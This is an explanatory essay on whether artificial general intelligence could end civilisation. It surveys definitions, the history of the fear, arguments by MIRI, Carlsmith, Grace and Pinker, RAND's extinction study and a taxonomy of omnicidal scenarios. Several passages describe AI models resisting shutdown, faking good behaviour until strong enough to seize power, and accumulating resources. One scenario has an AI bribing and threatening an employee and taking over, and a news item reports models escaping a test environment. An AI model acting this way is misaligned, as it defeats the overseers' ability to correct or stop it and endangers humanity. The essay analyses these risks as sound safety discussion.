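# Would artificial general intelligence end civilisation, and do such fears overrate humanity's place in the universe?

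## What is meant by saying that AI could end civilisation, or that humans overrate themselves?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since the late 1950s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have worried that such machines could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. Others think there is little to fear, some of them because they believe the people who worry overestimate how much humans matter, whether to a machine, to the universe or morally.

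### AGI and superintelligence

There is no agreed test for AGI. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*). *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), instead uses a single well-educated adult as the standard. Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory, using tasks like those psychologists set for people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. They acknowledge that a total can therefore mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage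 would still have a kind of amnesia.

Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test on which Astra did very well, saw real progress but declined to call it AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", while adding that it was "sort of" here. Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Astra can lay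 out a circuit board, draft a tax return and help to improve a theorem about prime numbers. That is a good deal of human intellectual work, but whether it is "roughly the full range" depends on how many gaps one is willing to accept.

The argument for danger is mostly about superintelligence. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines this as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". AGI is a likely step towards superintelligence, because a machine that can do all human intellectual work, including designing AI, can design its own replacement. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, recursive AI, for a system that could run the whole cycle of AI research without human help, and they allow that it might arrive before or after AGI.

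### Four outcomes

"The end of civilisation" is a loose phrase, and people who use it may have any of four outcomes in mind.

One meaning of ending civilisation is a collapse that leaves survivors. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define collapse as a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology, economic capacity and institutions that keep a global civilisation going. The survivors may rebuild, even if it takes centuries.

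Human extinction means the death of every human being, which is much harder to cause than the collapse of civilisation. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived. Humans live all over the planet, and some depend far less than others on power grids and supply chains, so anyone who predicts extinction has to identify something that would kill those people too. Showing that AI could bring down the financial system and the communications network does not show that it could kill everyone.

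Disempowerment means that people permanently lose control over their collective future, though they remain alive and possibly rich. It can happen without machines rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slow version in which, as AI displaces people, institutions lose the feedback that kept them responsive to human interests. On Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, disempowerment requires that people have no realistic way to regain control. Handing over decisions is therefore not enough by itself, because people often delegate while keeping the power to change their minds.

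Existential catastrophe is the umbrella term for human extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) distinguishes it from extinction. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level forever, or a totalitarian regime with advanced technology might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Humans would survive in both cases but lose most of what their future could have held. Some extinctions would not count as existential catastrophes, such as humanity lasting until the universe eventually becomes unable to support life, or our descendants slowly evolving into a different species.

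A little probability shows how much hangs on these distinctions. Sienicki and Sienicki split the chance of an existential outcome into two parts, which one can write as

P(existential outcome) = p × (1 − Q) + r

Here p is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance that humanity, once in that catastrophe, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The last term, r, is the chance of reaching one of those three outcomes without such a catastrophe, for instance through slow disempowerment. Suppose, with invented figures, that p is 20% and Q is 95%. The catastrophe route then contributes only 1%. If r is 3%, the total is 4%, and three quarters of it comes from the route without a catastrophe. Two people who agree on p can still differ widely on existential risk because they disagree about Q.

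Writers also use the vocabulary inconsistently. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of "existential risk", to mean only extinction by AI. He estimates that a 0.1% cut in the probability would save over eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone now alive. That figure leaves out all the people who might have lived later, and most philosophers who write about existential catastrophe are concerned in large part with those people.

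### How the worry grew

For most of Western history, hardly anyone thought that humanity could die out for good. Salon's *We're all gonna die!* traces the later part of that confidence to Christianity. Christians believed that every soul was immortal and that God's plan for the cosmos could not go on without humanity. In the nineteenth century, religious belief weakened among the educated, and the second law of thermodynamics gave physicists reason to expect a cold, dead universe in the far future. Fear of a near end came with the hydrogen bomb. The American test Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times the expected force and threw radioactive particles around the globe. Some sceptics now blame the fear that AI will cause extinction on a high opinion of human importance, though that same opinion once made people sure that extinction was impossible.

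The British mathematician Irving John Good added thinking machines to the list of dangers early on. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better machine. People could then hand over every problem in science and technology to machines. The result might be Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

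In 1965 Good put the argument in the form that later writers quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He argued that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces the passage and also shows that he thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early.

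In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that AI could end civilisation. Quillette's sceptical retrospective, *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On*, credits the book more than any other with moving the subject from "silly" to "serious". In its summary, Bostrom argued that several paths lead to superintelligence and that the final stage of development would be fast. The first superintelligent system would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. Its final goals might have nothing to do with human welfare, and controlling it would be extraordinarily difficult, so the default outcome was very likely doom.

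In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the "risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Someone could sign the statement and still think extinction improbable, since it is sensible to take precautions against improbable disasters. MIRI goes much further, holding that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, brought that claim to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

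In 2026 the subject became ordinary news. In July it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That summer Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. By early September he was setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers agreed to sit on its advisory panel, mainly because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had avoided reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book because he feared the moral responsibilities he might have to face. When a colleague gave him a copy, he finished it within a day and found it better than he had expected.

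Among the sceptics, Michael Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, compared fears of AI extinction to panic over Covid. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the idea a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* used AI companies' own warnings to argue against them. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander debated the issue publicly in Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) and then Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

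### Four versions of the insignificance objection

To call the fear a panic or a sales pitch is to make a claim about the people who spread it. The insignificance objection is a claim about humanity's place in things. The name covers any argument that fear of an AI catastrophe depends on overrating humanity, and at least four arguments fit the description:

1. Motive: humans are too unimportant for a superintelligence to bother attacking them.
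2. Evidence: the cosmos is silent, which shows that catastrophes of this kind do not happen.
3. Value: the end of humanity would not matter.
4. Successor: AI would be a better heir to the future than we are.

Writers often mention the motive version in passing. Quillette's retrospective on Bostrom, for example, suggests that a curious superintelligence might keep Earth and its people as an "organism lab" while it colonised Mars, Mercury and Venus and mined the asteroid belt.

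The evidence version appears in *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, an online essay that begins from the Copernican principle, the working assumption that our place and time in the universe are not special. If an AI could seize this planet and go on growing, something similar has probably happened around many other stars. Some of those stars should by now have brightened, dimmed or vanished in ways that known physics does not explain. Nobody has seen that happen. The essay concludes that, unless we are unique, something halts the growth before it becomes visible from afar.

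Some views in academic philosophy resemble the value version. Greaves reports that philosophers disagree about whether early human extinction would be enormously bad, or bad at all. Some doubt that failing to bring future people into existence wrongs or harms anyone. Some give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and others point to what humans do to animals. None of these reasons depends on the size of the universe, so the popular thought that we are too small to matter is a separate argument. Greaves also partly supports the successor version. She writes that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if AI replaced humans as the dominant beings on Earth, provided that the AI had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special.

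"Overrating humanity" can mean assuming that a machine would find us worth attacking, that Earth is exceptional in the universe, that our survival has great value, or that the future ought to belong to our own kind.

The versions also bear on different parts of the expected harm from AI, which can be thought of as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. The motive and evidence versions are reasons to think a catastrophe is unlikely, while the value and successor versions are reasons to think it would be less bad, however likely it is. Reducing either number to zero would be enough to remove the worry, but an argument about one number does not change the other.

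So a person can consistently accept one version and reject the rest. An astronomer might find the argument from the silent sky convincing and still regard extinction as the worst possible event. A successionist, someone who thinks that AI should, or may acceptably, take humanity's place, can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that superintelligence would displace us, and welcome it. Accepting the value version also doesn't settle how to judge every outcome. Greaves observes that people who see no great harm in extinction are still likely to count a permanent, technologically enforced tyranny as a catastrophe.

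## Why would a superintelligent AI be a danger to everyone?

The main argument does not assume that a superintelligence would hate people, or that its makers would mean any harm. It has five premises:

1. People will build superintelligent AI.
2. That AI will pursue goals, making plans and changing them when something gets in the way.
3. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers want it to have.
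4. Most goals give an AI reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
5. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would be able to overpower it.

Together, these premises imply that people will at some point build a machine whose goals conflict with theirs, and will lose to it. Few critics reject a premise outright. More often they accept a weak version and deny that it implies danger, so it matters how strong each premise has to be for the conclusion to follow.

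### Building AI that pursues goals

The leading AI companies say they want to build AGI, and competition between countries adds to the pressure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a country which expects its rival to get there first has a motive to hurry and skimp on safety. In 2024 a US government commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so the race they fear can still be avoided.

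MIRI says a system pursues a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term result, whether or not it has feelings. Stockfish, the top chess program, does this on a chessboard. It keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does, and if a move blocks its plan, it switches to another at once. MIRI argues that any machine able to finish long, complicated jobs will have to work similarly, because such jobs keep going wrong and a machine that stops at every obstacle never finishes. Companies want AI that can finish these jobs, so they will build AI that pursues goals.

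Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that "goal-directed" can describe very different systems. At one extreme is a utility maximiser, which puts a value on every possible outcome and always does whatever it expects to produce the most value. Such a system would often have an interest in controlling everything. But no physical machine can do all the calculations, and plenty of useful machines don't come close to this ideal. Grace imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of rules of the form "if X, then Y". It keeps the house tidy but never searches for strange new ways to make it tidier or modifies itself to pursue tidiness more consistently. She calls systems like this weak pseudo-agents.

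Customers might well prefer AI systems that aren't maximisers. If maximisers do terrible things whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, that is a good reason not to buy one. Grace suggests that employers similarly prefer staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

Part of her case is out of date. In 2022 she could imagine an economy where most demand was for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and then stop. Companies now build agents that plan and carry out whole projects, and Rendall and colleagues say coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. It is hard to see how a fixed list of rules could do that work. Still, a system can be very persistent about a software project without treating the rest of the planet as raw material for it, and MIRI's point about long jobs shows only that such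 systems would be persistent. So the premise about goals looks true in a modest form, and the other premises have to explain why modest goal pursuit would be deadly.

### Why the goals might be wrong

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. If so, a machine intelligent enough to work out what is right would not necessarily do it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. More intelligence makes the program better at losing. It will not make the program try to win, or try to end poverty, even if it comes to understand perfectly well what people mean by "good".

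The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that intelligence and particular goals might still be strongly correlated in practice. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* describes a similar suggestion from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asks what values a machine would be likely to pick up from human writing. One candidate is love of cute animals, which is very popular on the internet. The thesis therefore removes one reason to be confident that AI will be good, but the argument needs its claim about training to give a reason to think AI will be bad.

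To build a modern AI, developers start with a neural network, which is a vast set of adjustable numbers, and run an automatic procedure that nudges the numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the AI's goals into it line by line, and MIRI describes the results as "grown", not designed. The scores measure behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour.

MIRI compares AI training to natural selection, which in effect scored our ancestors only on how successfully they passed on their genes. The people it produced mostly want other things, such as sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI likewise expects AI to end up with goals that match the training target well enough during training but diverge from it later.

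Researchers divide the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing the right goal, and inner alignment means getting a machine to adopt whatever goal was chosen. Fairy tales about badly worded wishes illustrate failures of outer alignment. MIRI thinks developers face a more basic problem, because they have no reliable way to give a machine any goal they choose.

Engineers can test most products, find the faults and fix them. MIRI argues that this is unreliable for an AI that has the wrong goals and is clever enough to understand its situation, because such an AI has every reason to behave well until it is strong enough not to need to. Similarly, you would learn little about whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they knew you were watching. If MIRI is right, the test that matters comes when the AI is able to take over, and that test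 cannot be repeated.

Carlsmith is less pessimistic because he thinks a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and developers have some control over those. He agrees that it would be very difficult to build a capable system that would never seek power under any circumstances. Selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, but he admits that a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies that people catch.

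Grace argues that humans disagree about values, and would probably go on disagreeing after any amount of reflection, so "human values" cover a range. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than a future run by somebody else, so alignment need not be perfect. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, since leaving out one thing could ruin the result. For example, an AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in that sense too, since a face without a nose looks dreadful. But programs that learn from photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose, and she sees no reason why AI should be worse at learning values than faces.

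This is a good reply to the claim that human values are too complicated for AI to learn, but a weaker one to MIRI. MIRI objects that a machine could learn our values and not act on them, much as it could pass an ethics exam without being ethical. A face generator avoids this problem because it only has to produce the picture. Grace herself allows that if training accidentally creates a system that only pretends to have the right goals, its real goals could be almost anything.

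MIRI's evolutionary analogy also has a weakness. Developers can at least try to look ahead, examine what an AI wants and correct it before the next generation, which natural selection never did with our ancestors. Carlsmith makes the related point that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI. It is very unclear how much that control will help. So far, the evidence better supports uncertainty about whether training will work than MIRI's confidence that it will fail.

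### Different goals, the same means

Even if an AI ends up with the wrong goals, most wrong goals sound harmless, so the argument needs a reason to think they would lead to conflict with us. That reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reason to seek the same means. MIRI's example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. If somebody switches the AI off, the ball stays at the bottom, and it probably stays there if somebody gives the AI a new goal. So the AI has reason to prevent both, though it has no fear of death and no opinion about people. The same reasoning applies to almost any other task. Money, computers, energy and influence are also useful for most tasks.

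Pinker's best-known objection is that this confuses intelligence with a desire for power. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* he argued that intelligence is separate from wanting anything. Humans have both intelligence and a taste for dominance because both evolved through natural selection, which is a competition, but an engineer building an intelligent machine does not have to include that taste. In his exchange with Aaronson he mocked people for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* quoted the line as evidence that he had not understood the other side, and wondered whether he had ever read about instrumental convergence.

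Pinker has a point in separating intelligence from desire, but the people he is criticising accept and rely on a very similar idea, the orthogonality thesis. They agree that a superintelligence need not enjoy power. They argue that it would find power useful, as a company finds money useful without being greedy in the way a person is. Pinker's argument does defeat the cruder view that machines would turn on us because clever creatures generally dominate stupid ones, but it doesn't refute this claim about power's usefulness.

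Instrumental convergence shows that an AI would have some reason to seek power, but, as Grace objects, this is far from showing that seizing power would be its best move. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe would help, but taking control would be so difficult that she spends almost no time trying. The same is true of nearly every human goal. Similarly, an AI that wanted to increase Amazon's market share might do best by selling people a huge amount of stuff.

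The danger also depends on how far ahead an AI plans. Someone who only wants to win a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to play better chess. Humans plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so Grace doubts that companies will pay for machines that care about the very distant future.

MIRI would answer that conquest is hard for Grace because she is one human among billions, but it might be easy for a superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system could behave well for years while rebellion was too risky, then stop when its circumstances changed. Both answers are reasonable, but they make instrumental convergence depend on how powerful the AI is, because a weak system could want power without it being worthwhile to try to seize it.

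Mathematicians and philosophers have tried to prove that seeking power helps achieve most goals. In a toy example, shutting an AI down leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves nine others open. If its goal is a random ranking of these ten outcomes, there is a nine in ten chance that the AI must stay on to reach the best one. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a more serious model in 2015, and Alexander Turner and colleagues published another in 2021. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to such results and argues that they affect both models.

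The toy example counts possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. If training tends to produce AI that accepts correction, it doesn't help to know that most other conceivable AIs would resist. Preferring to stay on is also far from being willing to disempower humanity to do so. Instrumental convergence is convincing as a tendency, and it becomes frightening when an AI also has very ambitious goals and the ability to act on them.

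### Whether intelligence is enough to win

Carlsmith, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, compares what AI companies are doing to building "a second advanced species". The comparison brings to mind chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, supposedly because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

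MIRI asks us to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than we do, getting through about two hundred years of thinking each week. A modern army would beat an eleventh-century one because of its technology, and on this view a superintelligence would beat us for the same reason. MIRI admits that progress would also depend on experiments, which take time. But it expects a fast thinker to avoid much of this delay by planning more carefully and by working with very small machines or microorganisms that allow quicker experiments.

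Grace thinks this gives individual intelligence too much credit. In Grace's example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from other people, living and dead, who shared what they found out and learned to work together. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

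The cleverest people don't run the world either. Grace cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and an AI might start with none of them. Employers may refuse to rely on a system whose motives they can't check. People will also have AI tools, so a superintelligent AI should be compared with humans using the latest tools, not unaided ones.

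All this is a strong argument against the idea that one machine, slightly cleverer than a person, would take over the world in a week, but a much weaker one against MIRI's nation of scientists. Software can copy itself, and the copies can share what they learn, so AI could acquire what Grace says made humans powerful. She partly agrees, and guesses that AI would be better than people both at absorbing humanity's accumulated knowledge and at coordinating. She ultimately thinks the answer depends on how much total ability AI has. AI with slightly more than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but AI equal to a million of today's civilisations probably could.

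Between those extremes, a lot depends on how quickly AI improves, how much of it works towards its own ends, and whether people catch early attempts in time. Carlsmith sees early attempts as a serious source of hope. A system that stole money or seized some infrastructure and then failed would alarm people, and governments might respond with recalls, new laws or bans. But he also has doubts, because later systems would be better at hiding the same tendencies, and early evidence may not settle the matter, just as the first calculations of the greenhouse effect in 1896 did not.

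Grace's last objection is that the whole argument, applied to corporations, seems to prove that they will end the world. A large corporation pursues goals that nobody knows how to match exactly to human values, seeks money and influence, and can do things that no individual can. Corporations cause plenty of trouble, but few people expect them to end the world.

The obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, so their abilities are limited by what people can do, and their employees and owners mostly want to go on living. Carlsmith mentions both constraints. Grace anticipates this answer and says the argument should then state what makes AI different. That is fair, and the difference can be stated. A corporation that decided to exterminate humanity would struggle to find people willing to help, whereas sufficiently capable AI would not need people. But this means the danger comes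 from AI that can operate without us, not from every system that is powerful and slightly misaligned.

### Default disaster or a chain of probabilities

People who accept all of this reasoning can still disagree widely about how likely disaster is. In a statement that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote with four colleagues, MIRI treats disaster as the default. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. They argue that a good outcome requires an AI with a rather special set of goals, that current methods cannot produce one, and that almost any other AI would lead to a bad outcome. They do not reach their estimate by multiplying probabilities. MIRI also rejects the claim that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones because we don't know what a superintelligence would want. It compares this to saying that you have a 50% chance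 of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose.

Carlsmith breaks the risk into six claims about what will happen by 2070. He gives each one a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

| Claim | Probability if the claims above are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and can afford, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
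| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that will not seek power are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

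So Carlsmith's original answer was about 5%. In May 2022 he revised it to more than 10%.

His claim differs from MIRI's in several ways. He sets a date, while MIRI's claim is about what follows if nobody stops the research. The outcome he considers is human disempowerment, with or without extinction. He also doesn't assume that AI improves explosively or that a single system ends up in charge. Many competing AIs could still leave humans with no say, just as chimpanzees are powerless even though humans have no single ruler.

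Small changes to the inputs change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures raises the product from 5% to 12%, while subtracting ten points from each lowers it to below 2%. Nobody can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these, so the method cannot distinguish between these results. Someone who now regards the first two claims as settled, but keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, gets almost 10%. Carlsmith tried low and high values himself and got results from about 1% to about 40%.

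Reaching MIRI's figure takes much more. Raising the probability of the claim about the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 95%, with the others unchanged, brings the total to only 12%. Raising the claim about total disempowerment to 95% as well brings it to 29%. Even if the first two claims are certain and the other four are each 95% likely, the total is 81%. To expect disaster with more than 90% confidence, one has to be very sure of every step or believe that there are many routes to disaster outside the chain.

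Soares believes the second of these. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. One complaint about multiplying a chain of probabilities, as Carlsmith does, is that it gives too low an answer whatever the subject. Yudkowsky named this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to say 98%, so they say 80% or 90%, and six steps at 90% come to only 53%. They also find it hard to judge each step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If misaligned AI had just done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, many reassuring assumptions would already have failed, and the next step should look more likely than it does today.

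*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to framing the question, as Carlsmith does, around what would have to go wrong. One could instead ask what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that safety requires a technical solution, its adoption by every major developer, and lasting protection against reckless newcomers, and that each has an 80% chance if the ones before it succeed. The chance of safety is then 51%, so multiplying probabilities, which made disaster look unlikely under Carlsmith's framing, now makes it look about as likely as not.

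Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. He calls his estimate a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six claims being true. He also redid the calculation with three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to his original answer. Some events do require several things to happen, and using fewer steps in the calculation can hide that requirement without removing it. The objection that his method understates the risk is a good reason to treat 5% as uncertain and perhaps too low, but it doesn't support an estimate of 90%.

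Pinker objects that such numbers are far too precise to mean anything. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes him describing Alexander's 25 to 30% as "moods with decimal points". Five years earlier, Carlsmith had said that his own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He published the numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" is even vaguer, and because numbers let people find out where they disagree. His reasoning seems right. The 5% is not much use as a measurement, but a critic can look at the six figures behind it and identify which of Carlsmith's judgements they reject.

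Most of the dispute is about whether training can give a superintelligence the goals its developers intend. Disagreement over whether AI could overpower humanity shrinks as the AI in question gets stronger, and Grace accepts that enough AI probably could. Instrumental convergence also matters much less if the goals are right, since an AI that shared our aims would gather resources to advance them. Nothing similar narrows the disagreement over training. MIRI holds that no amount of good behaviour in a safe test can show what a system would do once it had a real chance to take over. Grace thinks that AI may learn our values about as well as it has learned what our faces look like. Carlsmith put the chance that the problem would prove unmanageable at 40%.

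## By what routes could civilisation or the human species come to an end?

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the two routes that experts mostly worry about: people could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. Loss of control could happen slowly and without an attack, as people hand over one job after another to machines.

### Why extinction is harder than collapse

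A disaster could wreck civilisation by disabling enough power grids, ports, banks and governments at once and preventing repairs. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach remote islands, Arctic villages and people who had shut themselves away because they saw it coming.

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, says that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill all but about one person in every two million to leave fewer survivors than that.

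Arguing that civilisation could collapse is also much easier than arguing that it would never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by a given date doesn't show that recovery is impossible. Survivors wouldn't have to restore today's institutions or technology, only rebuild enough to give humanity a decent future. Anyone who predicts permanent collapse has to explain what would stop survivors from ever rebuilding that much.

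### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 Vermeer and two colleagues published a RAND report on whether AI could cause human extinction. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing us all, not whether it would want to. They examined three threats that people often call existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

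Nuclear war was the easiest route to dismiss. Nine countries together have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that if an AI somehow launched them all, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Billions might die, but some people would probably survive.

The team was less sure about disease. They thought engineered pathogens could probably be lethal enough, but something would still have to kill the communities that isolated themselves. They could not tell whether disease was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

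The researchers expected people to survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and somebody who deliberately made them on a huge scale could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the researchers were unsure what AI would contribute.

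According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these ways:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard but not quite impossible. That is fair, but it falls short of confirming the original hypothesis. The team also admitted that combined threats would make extinction more likely, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

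The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), asking why a superintelligence should limit itself to three methods that RAND had thought of. This is a reasonable warning against treating the study as proof of safety, but we can infer little about how likely extinction is from the possibility of an unknown method.

The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Netherlands' nine million people, and the country surrendered. An AI could likewise take control first and then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time.

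The comparison shows that taking power can require very few deaths. But the Dutch got their country back five years later because powerful allies outside it were still fighting. An AI takeover would be permanent only if nobody was left who could free humanity. An AI that had taken control would not necessarily want everyone dead.

### Five ways that nearly everyone could die

RAND considered extinction implausible in its three scenarios unless somebody intended it. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, include a scenario in which nobody does. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley, and his co-author is the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. By "omnicide" they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. They first ask whether anyone intended to kill, and then who. If an attacker means to kill only some people but nearly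 everyone dies, they still count the deaths as intentional. They illustrate each class with a story:

1. **Nobody intends it.** Robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Solar panels on farmland become more profitable than crops. People protest, but they have no economic or political power, and most of them starve.
2. **States.** Countries automate their industries and stop depending on trade with each other. They leave their borders to fleets of drones with fixed rules for retaliation. One violation leads to a series of automatic counterattacks, and the war kills almost everyone.
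3. **Institutions.** Robotics companies become self-sufficient and end up fighting their own governments. One company, in desperation, releases a disease after vaccinating its staff, and hopes to use the vaccine to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails.
4. **Individuals.** A small group that wants humanity dead uses AI and a realistic simulation of the world to practise an attack until it works.
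5. **AI.** An AI that runs a social media service bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a copy of an AGI. The two systems take over the internet, and win a war with the help of people who accept their rule. The survivors live pleasantly until the machines no longer need them, and then the machines use them and the rest of the living world as raw material.

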